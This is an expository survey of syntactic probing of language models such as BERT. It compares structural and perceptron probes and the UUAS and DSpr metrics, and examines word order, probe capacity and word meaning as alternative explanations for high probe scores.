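Hall Maudslay and colleagues wanted to know whether probing needs its own training methods. The structural probe's loss had no precedent in parsing research, and they saw no obvious benefit in it. Their experiment kept the probe's distance function and replaced only the loss, so the two probes had the same parameters. They reasoned that a "simple" probe is one with few parameters, so changing the loss does not make it less simple.

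### The experiment and its results

Both probes read the last of multilingual BERT's 12 layers, which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The nine languages were Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. For each language, Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the largest treebank in Universal Dependencies 2.4, kept at most 12,000 sentences, and split them 8:1:1 into training, development and test sets. They tuned hyperparameters separately for each language.

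The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. When the researchers recomputed the correlation using distances from each probe's predicted trees, the perceptron probe led by an average of only 0.0006. Larger differences in individual languages could still cancel out in that average.

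*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* followed the same design in six of these languages. Its RBF kernel showed a similar trade-off in three of them, with higher UUAS but lower DSpr.

### Japanese and Arabic

The perceptron probe's DSpr was especially low in Japanese and Arabic. This surprised Hall Maudslay and colleagues because, of the nine languages, only English has a larger Wikipedia than these two. Japanese had 1.18 million articles and Arabic 1.02 million, compared with 125,000 for Tamil. The researchers speculated that longer average sentences in the Japanese and Arabic treebanks were the cause.

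The perceptron loss makes this guess plausible. In a sentence of n words, only 2/n of the word pairs share an edge, which is 20% at 10 words and 5% at 40. The loss puts little constraint on the order of the remaining pairs, so DSpr depends more on untrained distances as sentences get longer. Rebuilding the distances from the predicted trees nearly closed the gap in both languages, which also suggests that the trees were sound and the error lay in the original distances between unlinked words. A comparison at equal sentence lengths would test the explanation, but the 2020 paper does not include one.

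The size of the Wikipedias matters less than it seems, because the structural probe extracted much better distances from the same vectors. When Chi and colleagues later trained structural probes on multilingual BERT, Arabic's DSpr was 0.822, close to the average of 0.824 over their 11 languages.

### Why the lead in edges disappears

UUAS and the rebuilt distances both come from the same predicted trees, but the perceptron probe leads clearly on one and barely on the other. This is because UUAS counts each wrong edge as one mistake, while a wrong edge can change few or many distances. In a 21-word sentence, misattaching one word at the end of a branch can change at most 20 of the 210 distances. Misattaching a 10-word clause can change 110, because every path between the clause and the other 11 words runs through the edge that attaches it.

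If the structural probe finds fewer correct edges but its trees give equally good distances, its wrong edges probably distort the distances less on average. Its training would encourage this, since its loss grows with the size of each distance error, whereas the perceptron loss does not depend on how far apart two wrongly linked words are in the gold tree.

### The dispute over which score should count

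Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommended UUAS. They argued that anyone who proposes a new metric must justify it, and that studying a metric should be separate from studying a model such as BERT. They saw no prior reason to prefer DSpr, and parsing researchers already knew UUAS well. UUAS also separated the two probes clearly, while the rebuilt distances did not. This suggested to them that it may be easier to get distances from a good tree than to get a tree from good distances.

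Familiarity is a good reason to report UUAS, but it doesn't show that UUAS measures the right thing. A clear difference between the probes isn't a reason to prefer UUAS either, because the original DSpr also separates them in all nine languages, in the opposite direction. The average lead of 0.0006 is between the two probes' rebuilt distances. To show that the tree is the better way to get distances, the perceptron probe's rebuilt distances would have to beat the structural probe's original ones.

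The demand for a justification is fair, and Hewitt and Manning had partly met it. Besides citing subject–verb agreement, they argued that distances depend less than heads do on disputed choices in grammar. Some linguists, for example, treat the article rather than the noun as the head of "a cat". If BERT's vectors followed that analysis, some of a probe's edges would be marked wrong against a treebank that makes the noun the head, even though the tree would have a similar shape.

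This argument is weak for short sentences. With articles as heads, the tree for "The dog chased a cat" is dog–The–chased–a–cat. It shares only two of the four gold edges, and its distances also have a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the gold distances. The argument works better for long sentences, because a shift of one or two steps matters less when distances are six or eight.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives a more convincing case for looking at distances. Hewitt applied a structural probe for BERT-large to four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted trees contained mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together. This mostly held even when the verb was wrongly plural, so the probe may not simply have been matching singular verbs to singular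 nouns. A low UUAS would have hidden this pattern. However, Hewitt tested only a handful of sentences and left a full study to future work.

Chi and colleagues, including Hewitt and Manning, replied to the 2020 paper that UUAS alone is not enough to evaluate the structural probe, because a probe can find every edge without reproducing the longer distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had made the same observation about their own probe, and thought it explained why the two probes scored differently. Chi and colleagues took it as a reason to report DSpr too.

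Pal and Pawar also concluded that UUAS is insufficient, but for a less persuasive reason. They suspected that BERT's sixth layer scored well because the probe formed so many connections that some were right by chance, and proposed that UUAS penalise false positives. UUAS already does this, because a predicted tree always has as many edges as the gold tree, so every wrong edge means that a correct one is missing.

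### What the last layer leaves open

The 2020 experiment was about probes rather than BERT, and a single layer is enough to show that the choice of score can reverse the probes' ranking, but not how large the perceptron probe's advantage is in other layers. A comparison of two later experiments on multilingual BERT indicates that the last layer is a poor place to look for trees with a structural probe. Chi and colleagues found that layers 7 and 8 worked best.

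| Structural probe | English UUAS | English DSpr | Finnish UUAS | Finnish DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* | 57.96 | 0.738 | 59.90 | 0.756 |
| Middle layers, Chi and colleagues | 80.1 | 0.817 | 76.3 | 0.812 |
| Untrained attention layers, Chi and colleagues | 57.4 | 0.659 | 54.9 | 0.621 |

The experiments differ in more than the layer, including in the amount of training data, so the gaps are approximate. Still, the structural probe's English UUAS makes the last layer look hardly better than a model with untrained attention layers. If the structural probe also scored about 58 in the 2020 experiment, the perceptron probe reached about 69 on the same vectors. A linear map would then exist that recovers many edges from the last layer, but structural training fails to find it.

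This would strengthen the practical case for the perceptron probe. It would also raise doubts about the fall in UUAS towards the top of BERT in structural probes' curves, because part of that fall could come from the training objective instead of the embeddings. On the other hand, the perceptron probe's lead could be unusually large at the last layer and shrink at layer 7, where structural training already recovers most edges. Training both probes on every layer and computing both scores each time would distinguish these possibilities. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's 2021 experiments cannot, because they evaluated each probe only on its own score.

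The lead may also depend on training details. On the last layer of BERT, Pal and Pawar's structural probe scored nearly nine UUAS points above the English figure in the table. Their model, data and training schedule all differed, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But the same loss produced such different scores that the 11.1-point lead should not be read as a fixed advantage of perceptron training.

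### Whether a probe should look like a parser

Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded from their results that, apart from limits on complexity, there was no reason to design a probe differently from a model built for the same task. They wrote that "a powerful probe seems to look a lot like a traditional parser". They also argued that an unfamiliar method makes it harder to tell whether a result reveals something about the embeddings or about the method.

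Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test the syntax distance hypothesis, a claim about the geometry of the embedding space. They compared this claim to the claim that older word vectors encode analogies as fixed offsets, and they expected other researchers to make different trade-offs. A probe that finds more edges is not evidence against the hypothesis, because the structural probe need not be the best tool for finding edges even if the hypothesis is true.

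The experiment also tests only part of the case for using parsers as probes. Many parsers score an edge with a bilinear function such as h_iᵀWh_j, where W is a learned matrix. This score need not correspond to a distance, and it can change when the two words swap places, which lets the parser distinguish a head from its dependent. The perceptron probe uses a parser's loss but keeps Hewitt and Manning's symmetric distance function. Its success shows that a standard parsing loss works with that function, but not that every small parser would work as well.

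A higher UUAS does not by itself mean that the perceptron probe found "more syntax in BERT", as Hall Maudslay and colleagues put it. Training with the new loss might also help the probe find more edges from word identity or position. Hewitt and Manning had argued that their probe could not simply learn to parse from any informative input, because it scored poorly on vectors without sentence context. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported no such baseline for either probe in 2020, although Hall Maudslay and Cotterell added some a year later.

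### How later studies pair training with scoring

Most later studies train the structural probe on all distances but report how many edges it finds:

| Study | Training target | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, structural probe | All distances | DSpr |
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, perceptron probe | Gold tree | UUAS |
| Pal and Pawar | All distances | UUAS |
| *Derivational Probing* | All distances | UUAS |
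| *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* | All distances | Whether the predicted tree contains each gold edge |
| *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* | All distances | UUAS, overall and for each grammatical relation |
| *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* | All distances | Predicted distances between chosen words |

Habit and ready-made code may explain this better than any argument about objectives. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, for example, builds on Hewitt and Manning's own implementation. The mismatch is harmless if structural training misses edges at the same rate everywhere. If it misses more edges in some layers, or between distant words, comparisons between layers or relations will partly reflect the training objective. A perceptron probe trained on the same data would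 show whether that happens.

Structural training is the better choice when researchers interpret the distances themselves. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The embedded subject and verb are one edge apart in both, so a consistent difference in their predicted distance may reflect structure that the treebank does not record. Even with structural training, the predicted distances match edge counts only loosely. The gold distances for the study's two kinds of word pair are 1 and 2, but typical predictions in the baseline condition are about 2 to 3.

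Perceptron training would not support this kind of reading, because it would seldom adjust the distance between words that the probe already links correctly, such as "he" and "ate". The method of Chi and colleagues would have the same problem. They plotted the transformed difference between each head and its dependent and found clusters for grammatical relations. Structural training pushes all these differences towards length 1, but perceptron training would let their lengths vary.

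Some later probes resemble parsers without using the perceptron probe's loss. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses DepProbe, which learns one matrix for the distances between all pairs of words and another for the relation between each word and its head, then combines them into a directed, labelled tree. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) trains probes to predict the actions of a parser that builds a tree incrementally, and evaluates them with both directed and undirected attachment scores.

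Searches for the perceptron probe by name and by method found only one later use, in 2021 experiments by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, who had both worked on the original comparison. Such searches can miss work that uses the same loss under another name. Two of the 2020 authors, Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell, also worked on *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, which returned to the structural probe's loss and reported both UUAS and DSpr.

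## Word order, probe capacity and word meaning as sources of a high score

A probe can find many correct edges even if the language model has learned no syntax. The probe may link words because they are close together, because training on the treebank has taught it to parse, or because their meanings are related, as with "dog" and "chased", and each of these explanations needs a separate test.

### Fixed trees that ignore the words

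The left-to-right chain matches almost half the edges in Hewitt and Manning's English test set, but another guess based only on position can do better. Many English objects have an article or adjective in front of them, so the edge from the verb to its object often skips at least one word. The chain always misses these edges because it links only adjacent words.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell added a stronger baseline, the majority tree, which predicts the same tree for all sentences of a given length. They built it in four steps:

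1. Group the training sentences by length.
2. For each length, count how often each pair of positions shares an edge in the gold trees.
3. Find the tree over these positions with the largest total count. Prim's algorithm does this if every count has a minus sign.
4. Predict this tree for every test sentence of that length.

Sentences of more than 40 words are too rare for reliable counts, so for these they used the chain.

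Suppose the training data contains three sentences of four words. The table shows which positions share an edge in each:

| Positions | The dog barked loudly | She saw a cat | Dogs chase black cats | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 2–3 | Yes | | | 1 |
| 2–4 | | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3–4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The majority tree has the edges 1–2, 2–4 and 3–4. It finds eight of the nine gold edges, while the chain finds seven.

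On the training sentences, no fixed tree based on length and position alone can recover more gold edges than the majority tree. The number of gold edges that a fixed tree recovers is the sum of the counts on its edges, and the third step maximises this sum.

A probe can also combine position with word identity. It might learn, for example, that an article usually links to a word one or two places later. To measure this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on layer 0 of each language model and on a baseline called Fast+Pos. Fast+Pos joins BERT's 768-number position vector to a 300-number vector from fastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector built partly from its spelling. Neither layer 0 nor Fast+Pos contains information about the other words in the sentence.

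Probes can recover word order from BERT's vectors. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their orthogonal probe to predict linear distance, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.979 with the true values, compared with 0.842 for syntactic distance. But linear distance was easiest to extract at layer 4 of BERT-large and much harder towards the top, while their standard probe for syntactic distance did best at layer 17. If the probe were recovering trees from word order alone, both scores should peak in the same layers.

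The choice of baseline matters a lot for DSpr. On ordinary English sentences, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's 2021 structural probe for BERT scored only 0.078 higher than the majority tree, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probes for BERT-large had beaten the chain by at least 0.28. The different baseline probably explains part of this gap, but the 2021 probes also had much less training and may have been weaker as a result.

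### A model trained on shuffled sentences

Another way to test the role of word order is to remove it from the language model's training. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that Sinha and colleagues pre-trained in 2021 on sentences with their words in random order. Such a model can learn which words occur in the same sentence but not how English arranges them. The 2026 study trained structural probes on this model's vectors with the same treebank and settings as for BERT.

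The best UUAS at any depth was 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. This is no better than chance, since a random tree would contain just under two of the 20 or so edges in an average development sentence, or nearly 10%.

The result is evidence against the idea that the treebank and the probe can produce good trees from any vectors. It does not show that BERT's probe relies on word order instead of syntax, because shuffling destroys both. A model trained on sentences with shuffled words can't learn that English verbs precede their objects, or which noun an adjective modifies.

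The shuffled model's score is also suspiciously low. Hewitt and Manning's probe reached a UUAS of 26.8 on ELMo's layer 0 from the words alone. The shuffled model's vectors should also identify the words, especially in the lowest layers, but its UUAS stayed between 8.4 and 9.3 at every depth. Something besides the missing word order may therefore have lowered the score, such as the scale of the vectors or an error in matching them to words. Probing an ordinary RoBERTa in the same way would help find the cause, but the study compares the shuffled model with BERT.

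The study also found that some of the easiest relations for BERT became some of the hardest. Links within fixed phrases such as "as well as" fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. The study suggests that BERT may learn such phrases as adjacent words in a set order. That is plausible, but rankings among scores close to chance are weak evidence for it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

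A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with control tasks, which replace the linguistic labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 7. The labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising them.

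Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe labels 97% of words correctly with real tags and 92% with random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang found that neural-network probes with a hidden layer were almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best solution to this control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from training and guesses the most common label for new words. If 10% of the test words are new and this guess is right for a fifth of them, the table scores 92%.

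Control tasks for trees need a different design, because a tree does not have one label per word. Limisiewicz and Mareček generated a random tree for each sentence and trained their probes to reproduce its distances and depths. They measured the correlations on the training sentences, since training on those sentences could not help a probe predict the random tree of a new sentence. They defined selectivity as the average correlation on the syntactic, lexical and positional tasks minus the average on the two random tasks.

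| | Standard probe | Orthogonal probe | Orthogonal probe, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distances | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Random depths | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Average of the real tasks | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Selectivity | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that the orthogonal constraint makes the probe less prone to memorisation. The improvement comes mostly from depth. For distance, the gap between the probe's scores on real and random trees widens only from 0.601 to 0.622.

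Even the correlation of 0.242 may overstate how much the standard probe memorised. A probe whose only trainable weights were the 1,024 in the scaling vector still reached a correlation of 0.149 on random distances, though such a small probe could hardly memorise thousands of trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that their probes learn basic properties of trees, such as the fact that two neighbours of the same word are two steps apart.

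The scoring method is another possible explanation. Hewitt and Manning's definition of DSpr doesn't specify whether to include each word's zero distance to itself. If it is included, a probe that orders all the other words at random has an expected correlation of 3/(n + 1) in a sentence of n words, ignoring ties. The average over lengths 5 to 50 is 0.146, almost exactly what the scaling vector achieved. No word's depth is known in advance in this way, and the scaling vector's correlation for depth was only 0.008.

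Another result fits this explanation. When Limisiewicz and Mareček penalised large weights most strongly, the correlation with random distances fell to 0.155 and with random depths to 0.010. If about 0.15 comes from the scoring method, the distance probes memorised very little.

This control task also tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's. Memorising training trees doesn't help a probe on new sentences, which are the ones used to score real syntax. A probe could still learn general facts about words, such as that articles attach to nouns, and use them on any sentence. Random trees can't measure this, because they give a word no consistent role across sentences. Vectors without context, such as ELMo's layer 0, better test what the probe can do with word identity.

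### When a probe learns to parse

Chen and colleagues used this test instead of a control task for their hyperbolic probe. They argued that a good probe should be sensitive to syntax in the vectors without being a powerful parser, so it should not score higher than the linear probe on vectors that contain no syntax. Their probe met this condition.

They also showed what happens when a probe has too much capacity. They added a GRU, a small recurrent network that carries information from word to word through the sentence, and trained it together with the probe to predict both distance and depth. This table gives the UUAS with and without it:

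| Input | Linear probe | Linear probe with GRU | Hyperbolic probe | Hyperbolic probe with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 20.1 | 68.4 | 19.3 | 74.1 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 86.8 |

With the GRU, both probes learned to build good trees from vectors that only identify the words. For the linear probe, adding the GRU reduced BERT's lead over ELMo's layer 0 from 53.7 points to 10.9. ELMo's layer 1 also went from scoring below BERT to scoring above it.

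A GRU differs from a structural or perceptron probe in more than its number of parameters. A structural or perceptron probe computes the distance between two words from their two vectors alone. If those vectors only identify the words, the probe must predict the same distance for "dog" and "cat" in every sentence. A GRU can combine information from other words, which is much of what a parser has to do. Capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the linear probes' high scores on BERT.

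### Does BERT add information about syntax?

Pimentel and colleagues question the assumption that a probe should be weak. They define probing as an attempt to measure how much information the vectors R contain about a linguistic property T, such as a part of speech. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty, or entropy H, about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

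Nobody can compute this value directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of sentences and labels. A trained probe gives a lower bound, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex, and extracting the structure is no different from learning the task.

The same definition leads to a more radical conclusion. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, and processing cannot add information about T, so the vectors contain at most as much as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two words in context ever have exactly the same vector. This is a mild assumption, because there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences. It means that the vectors identify the sentence they came from, so nothing is lost either:

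I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

Because BERT gives every sentence different vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave every sentence different vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. These tasks give each word a fixed random label, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity also penalises probes for memorising, although people have to memorise words to know a language.

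Instead of using control tasks, "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared how much information powerful neural probes could extract from multilingual BERT and from fastText vectors in 11 languages. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. For naming the relation between a word and its head, it was higher for BERT in all 11, but by no more than 12% of the total uncertainty about the label. This second task tells the probe which words are linked, so the small gain doesn't show that BERT adds little when the probe has to find the links itself.

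Pimentel and colleagues estimated a negative gain for parts of speech in six languages. True mutual information cannot be negative, and they attribute the result to limited training data. In practice, a probe can fail to use information that is present, so its score depends partly on how easy that information is to extract.

They acknowledge another interpretation of probing, that BERT may make syntax easier to extract without adding information about it, though they knew of almost no attempt to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replies to the original argument by replacing the true probabilities with the beliefs of an agent that learns from data. More data can add information for such an agent, so the paradoxical equality no longer has to hold.

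The structural probe was designed to test for one particular form of encoding, not to measure total information. ELMo's layer-0 vectors, taken in order, identify the sentence just as BERT's do, so by the 2020 argument they contain the same information about its tree. The probe's much higher score on BERT is compatible with the theorem because the score reflects how accessible the tree is to this kind of probe.

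Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, extract labelled trees from language models without training a probe. Their method, tested on several open-source models, estimates mutual information and uses attention scores, which determine how much information each word's vector takes from the others. Having no extra network to train reduces the concern that the method itself has learned to parse. But attention scores are not word vectors, so the results can't confirm or refute the claim that distances between BERT's vectors follow the tree. Attention can also depend on word order and meaning, and removing the probe's parameters does not separate these from syntax.

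### Jabberwocky sentences

Words that share an edge are often related in meaning. A probe could link "baked" and "pizza" because pizzas are often baked, without any information about verbs and objects. Linguists have long used Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense, to distinguish syntax from meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that probing research had ignored this distinction, and tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

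The invented words came from a database of 358,534 one-syllable letter strings that look like English words but mean nothing. An earlier researcher had checked a subset of these by hand for plausibility. Adding regular English endings to that subset by rule produced 1,361 word types, or 2,377 when each possible grammatical use counts separately.

They then took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, part of Universal Dependencies, and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random invented words in the same grammatical form, such as an invented plural for a plural noun. For example, "The dog chases a cat" might become "The glorb snaves a plim". They kept function words such as "the" and "of", along with any content word they had no match for. The gold tree does not change, so the chain and the majority tree score the same on both versions.

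Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both probes on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using the large model in each case, then tested them on both versions of 1,398 sentences. They scored the perceptron probe on UUAS and the structural probe on DSpr. They reasoned that a probe that had learned to extract syntax should do equally well on both versions.

Every model scored lower on the Jabberwocky sentences. With the perceptron probe, the average loss was 15.4 points of UUAS. BERT's score fell from 78.9 to 67.1, according to Chervenak's later follow-up, *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*. That is a loss of 11.8 points, so the other two models must have lost about 17 on average. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT led Fast+Pos by 20.4 points.

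The structural probe gave a less favourable picture:

| Model | Lead over the majority tree, ordinary sentences | Lead, Jabberwocky sentences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2's DSpr fell to 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584. The percentages for BERT and RoBERTa look large partly because their leads were small to begin with. The majority tree scores the same in both conditions, so BERT's DSpr fell by only 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057.

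The perceptron result, a lead of 20 points on sentences full of invented words, is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain more than word meaning and position. The structural result is much weaker evidence, though the two results are hard to compare because each probe uses a different score.

### A weak model, a weak probe or unfamiliar words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that existing probes use cues from meaning and so should not be used to support claims about syntax. They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, noting that the drop might instead reflect a weakness in the probes.

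There is good reason to suspect that the way the probes are trained lowers their scores on Jabberwocky sentences. Training fits B to ordinary sentences, in which words with related meanings are often linked syntactically. Neither loss discourages B from using dimensions that encode meaning, as long as they help predict the tree. On Jabberwocky sentences those dimensions become noise, even if BERT also encodes the tree in other dimensions that a differently trained B could isolate. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommended training on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but did not have enough invented words to do so.

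The way Hall Maudslay and Cotterell represented invented words may also have made the drop larger. When a tokenizer split an invented word into pieces, they used only the vector for the first piece, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors for all the pieces. An ending such as the plural -s, often the best clue to an invented word's role, comes in a later piece. Self-attention can carry that information to the first piece's vector, but the probe never uses the later vectors directly.

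Replacing a word with an invented one removes syntactic information along with meaning. For example, "sleep" does not normally take an object, but "devour" does. An invented verb carries no such information, so a model may have no reliable way to determine how many of the nearby nouns depend on it.

Grammar alone does not always determine the gold tree. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", "fork" attaches to "ate", but in "She ate the pizza with olives", "olives" attaches to "pizza", and only the meaning of the words distinguishes the two cases. If invented words replace the nouns, as in Jabberwocky sentences, both trees are grammatical, but the treebank still counts only the original one as correct. A purely syntactic probe should therefore lose some accuracy on Jabberwocky sentences, and it is too strict to expect it to do as well on them as on the originals.

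### Real words that do not fit

Later experiments also used nonsensical sentences, but made them from real words. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with others that occur with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. In the version with a third of the words replaced, one sentence begins "Pierre Berry, 5,400 years old, shall join the board".

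Their probes were linear classifiers that predicted phrases rather than distances. One task was to name the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words, such as a noun phrase or a clause. The others were to mark each word's position in its phrase, with or without the phrase's type. This table shows RoBERTa's accuracy and, in brackets, its lead over a BERT model with random weights. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text.

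| Task | Ordinary text | One third replaced | Two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 84.4 (26.5) | 78.9 (26.2) | 73.7 (25.2) |
| Position in phrase | 95.9 (27.3) | 92.7 (25.6) | 90.2 (21.2) |
| Position and phrase type | 90.7 (38.7) | 86.1 (33.4) | 81.5 (31.3) |

Accuracy fell, but most of the lead over the random model remained, and for the smallest shared phrase the lead hardly changed. Arps and colleagues conclude that the models do learn phrase structure and that a probe can separate it from meaning. Their control task, which assigned a random label to each pair of words, supports this. Selectivity on the shared-phrase task fell only from 59.9 points on ordinary text to 56.2 with two thirds of the words replaced.

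Arps and colleagues attribute the smaller drop than in the Jabberwocky experiment to using words the models already knew. But they also always trained on altered sentences before testing on them, which could explain the difference equally well. The tasks and scores also differ, so the sizes of the two drops aren't directly comparable. Part of the drop may come from broken grammar, because some sentences in the stronger version are barely English, as Arps and colleagues acknowledge.

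Chervenak's experiment is closer to the original. It took Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, trained on ordinary text, and tested it on sentences in which some words had been replaced with real words that fit poorly. According to a detailed grammar, each replacement had to combine with the same kinds of words as the original, so an intransitive verb could replace only another intransitive verb. From ten candidates for each sentence, Chervenak chose the one whose new words were least associated with one another in the corpus. For example, "The company is being acquired" became "The freezer is being adjourned".

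On 500 of these altered sentences, UUAS fell from 76.4 to 52.4. Chervenak also had two people compare the structures of 80 pairs of original and altered sentences. On the 68 pairs that both judged to match, the score fell from 78.2 to 56.6, so broken grammar can't explain most of the loss. Ambiguity can't explain most of it either. Chervenak kept only altered sentences for which an automatic parser still produced the original tree, so they must have contained enough clues to find it.

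Unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain these drops either, because BERT had seen the replacement words in training. The combinations were new, but *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that the predictability of individual words hardly affects a structural probe's accuracy, so surprise alone is a less likely cause.

Chervenak's 24-point drop is about twice BERT's drop on the Jabberwocky sentences, which Chervenak takes as confirmation that the probe depends on relationships between the meanings of known words. The comparison is unsound because the earlier UUAS figures come from the perceptron probe and a different treebank. Real words might still lower the score more than invented ones, since a real word in the wrong place may give misleading cues from its meaning, while an invented word gives few such cues.

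The errors partly support an explanation based on meaning. Edges between two content words lost more accuracy on average than edges between a content word and a function word. But edges between articles and their nouns, which depend little on meaning, also lost accuracy. Many wrong edges led to a neighbour of the correct word, which suggests that the probe could still find roughly the right part of the sentence.

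Neither Chervenak nor Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained a probe on altered sentences, and Arps and colleagues did not take a probe trained on ordinary text and test it on altered text. Training a structural and a perceptron probe on each kind of text, and testing every probe on both kinds, would supply the missing comparisons. If training on altered sentences restored most of the lost accuracy, the probes trained on ordinary text had relied on meaning even though the vectors also held more purely syntactic information about the tree. If accuracy stayed low, the more likely explanation would be that the vectors lack this information or that a linear map cannot extract it.

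## Which dependencies the probes recover and which they miss

UUAS gives every edge the same weight, so the most common kinds of edge largely determine the score. In the Penn Treebank test set, six of the 41 grammatical relations make up 57% of the edges, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. These six relations link prepositions to their objects and to the words they modify, nouns to articles, adjectives and other nouns, and verbs to their subjects. Adverbial clauses, such as "because I forgot", account for less than 1% of the edges. A probe could miss them all and lose less than a point of UUAS, even though each mistake puts a whole clause in the wrong place in the tree.

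Two recent studies break down probe accuracy, one by the properties of each edge and the other by grammatical relation. Both used probes trained on distances, so neither shows which edges a perceptron probe would recover.

### Distance, depth and predictability

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank and checked whether the predicted trees contained each gold edge. The polar probe is a structural probe that also predicts the direction and label of each edge. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues introduced it in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). The 2025 study probed layer 16 of BERT-large and of two next-word predictors, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. That layer had given the best results for all three models in the 2024 paper.

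On held-out treebank sentences, accuracy fell as linked words were farther apart and as the depth of the head increased. At a head depth of 10, the trained probes did no better than distances computed directly from the model's vectors, without a learned matrix.

The predictability of the words, which the study measured as surprisal, made little difference. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word given the preceding words. Distance, depth and surprisal can vary together, so the study also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict which edges the polar probe would find. Distance and depth were again the most useful predictors, while surprisal had a weaker and less consistent effect.

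The study goes too far in inferring that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep dependencies. An unexpected word in an ordinary sentence still has a sensible context, whereas Chervenak's altered sentences combined several words that did not fit together, and UUAS fell sharply on them.

To vary one property at a time, the study also generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary. It scored the edge between a subject and its verb in four constructions:

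| Construction | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance from subject to verb |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance and number of intervening nouns |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth, distance and number of nouns |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, with each subject next to its verb |

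In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of only three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. These sentences have only one noun, so confusion between nouns cannot have caused the drop. The probe may instead have linked the subject to an adverb.

The study tested the effect of depth on the innermost clause of centre-embedded sentences, such as "the fox protects" in the example. The subject and verb of this clause are always adjacent, but accuracy still fell as more clauses surrounded them. Each extra clause also adds a noun and a verb, so depth may not be the only cause.

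Within a single centre-embedded sentence, distance mattered more than depth. In the example, "fox" and "protects" are next to each other, "cat" and "chases" are five positions apart, and "mouse" and "moves" are nine apart. The deepest pairs are also the closest, and the probes recovered them best.

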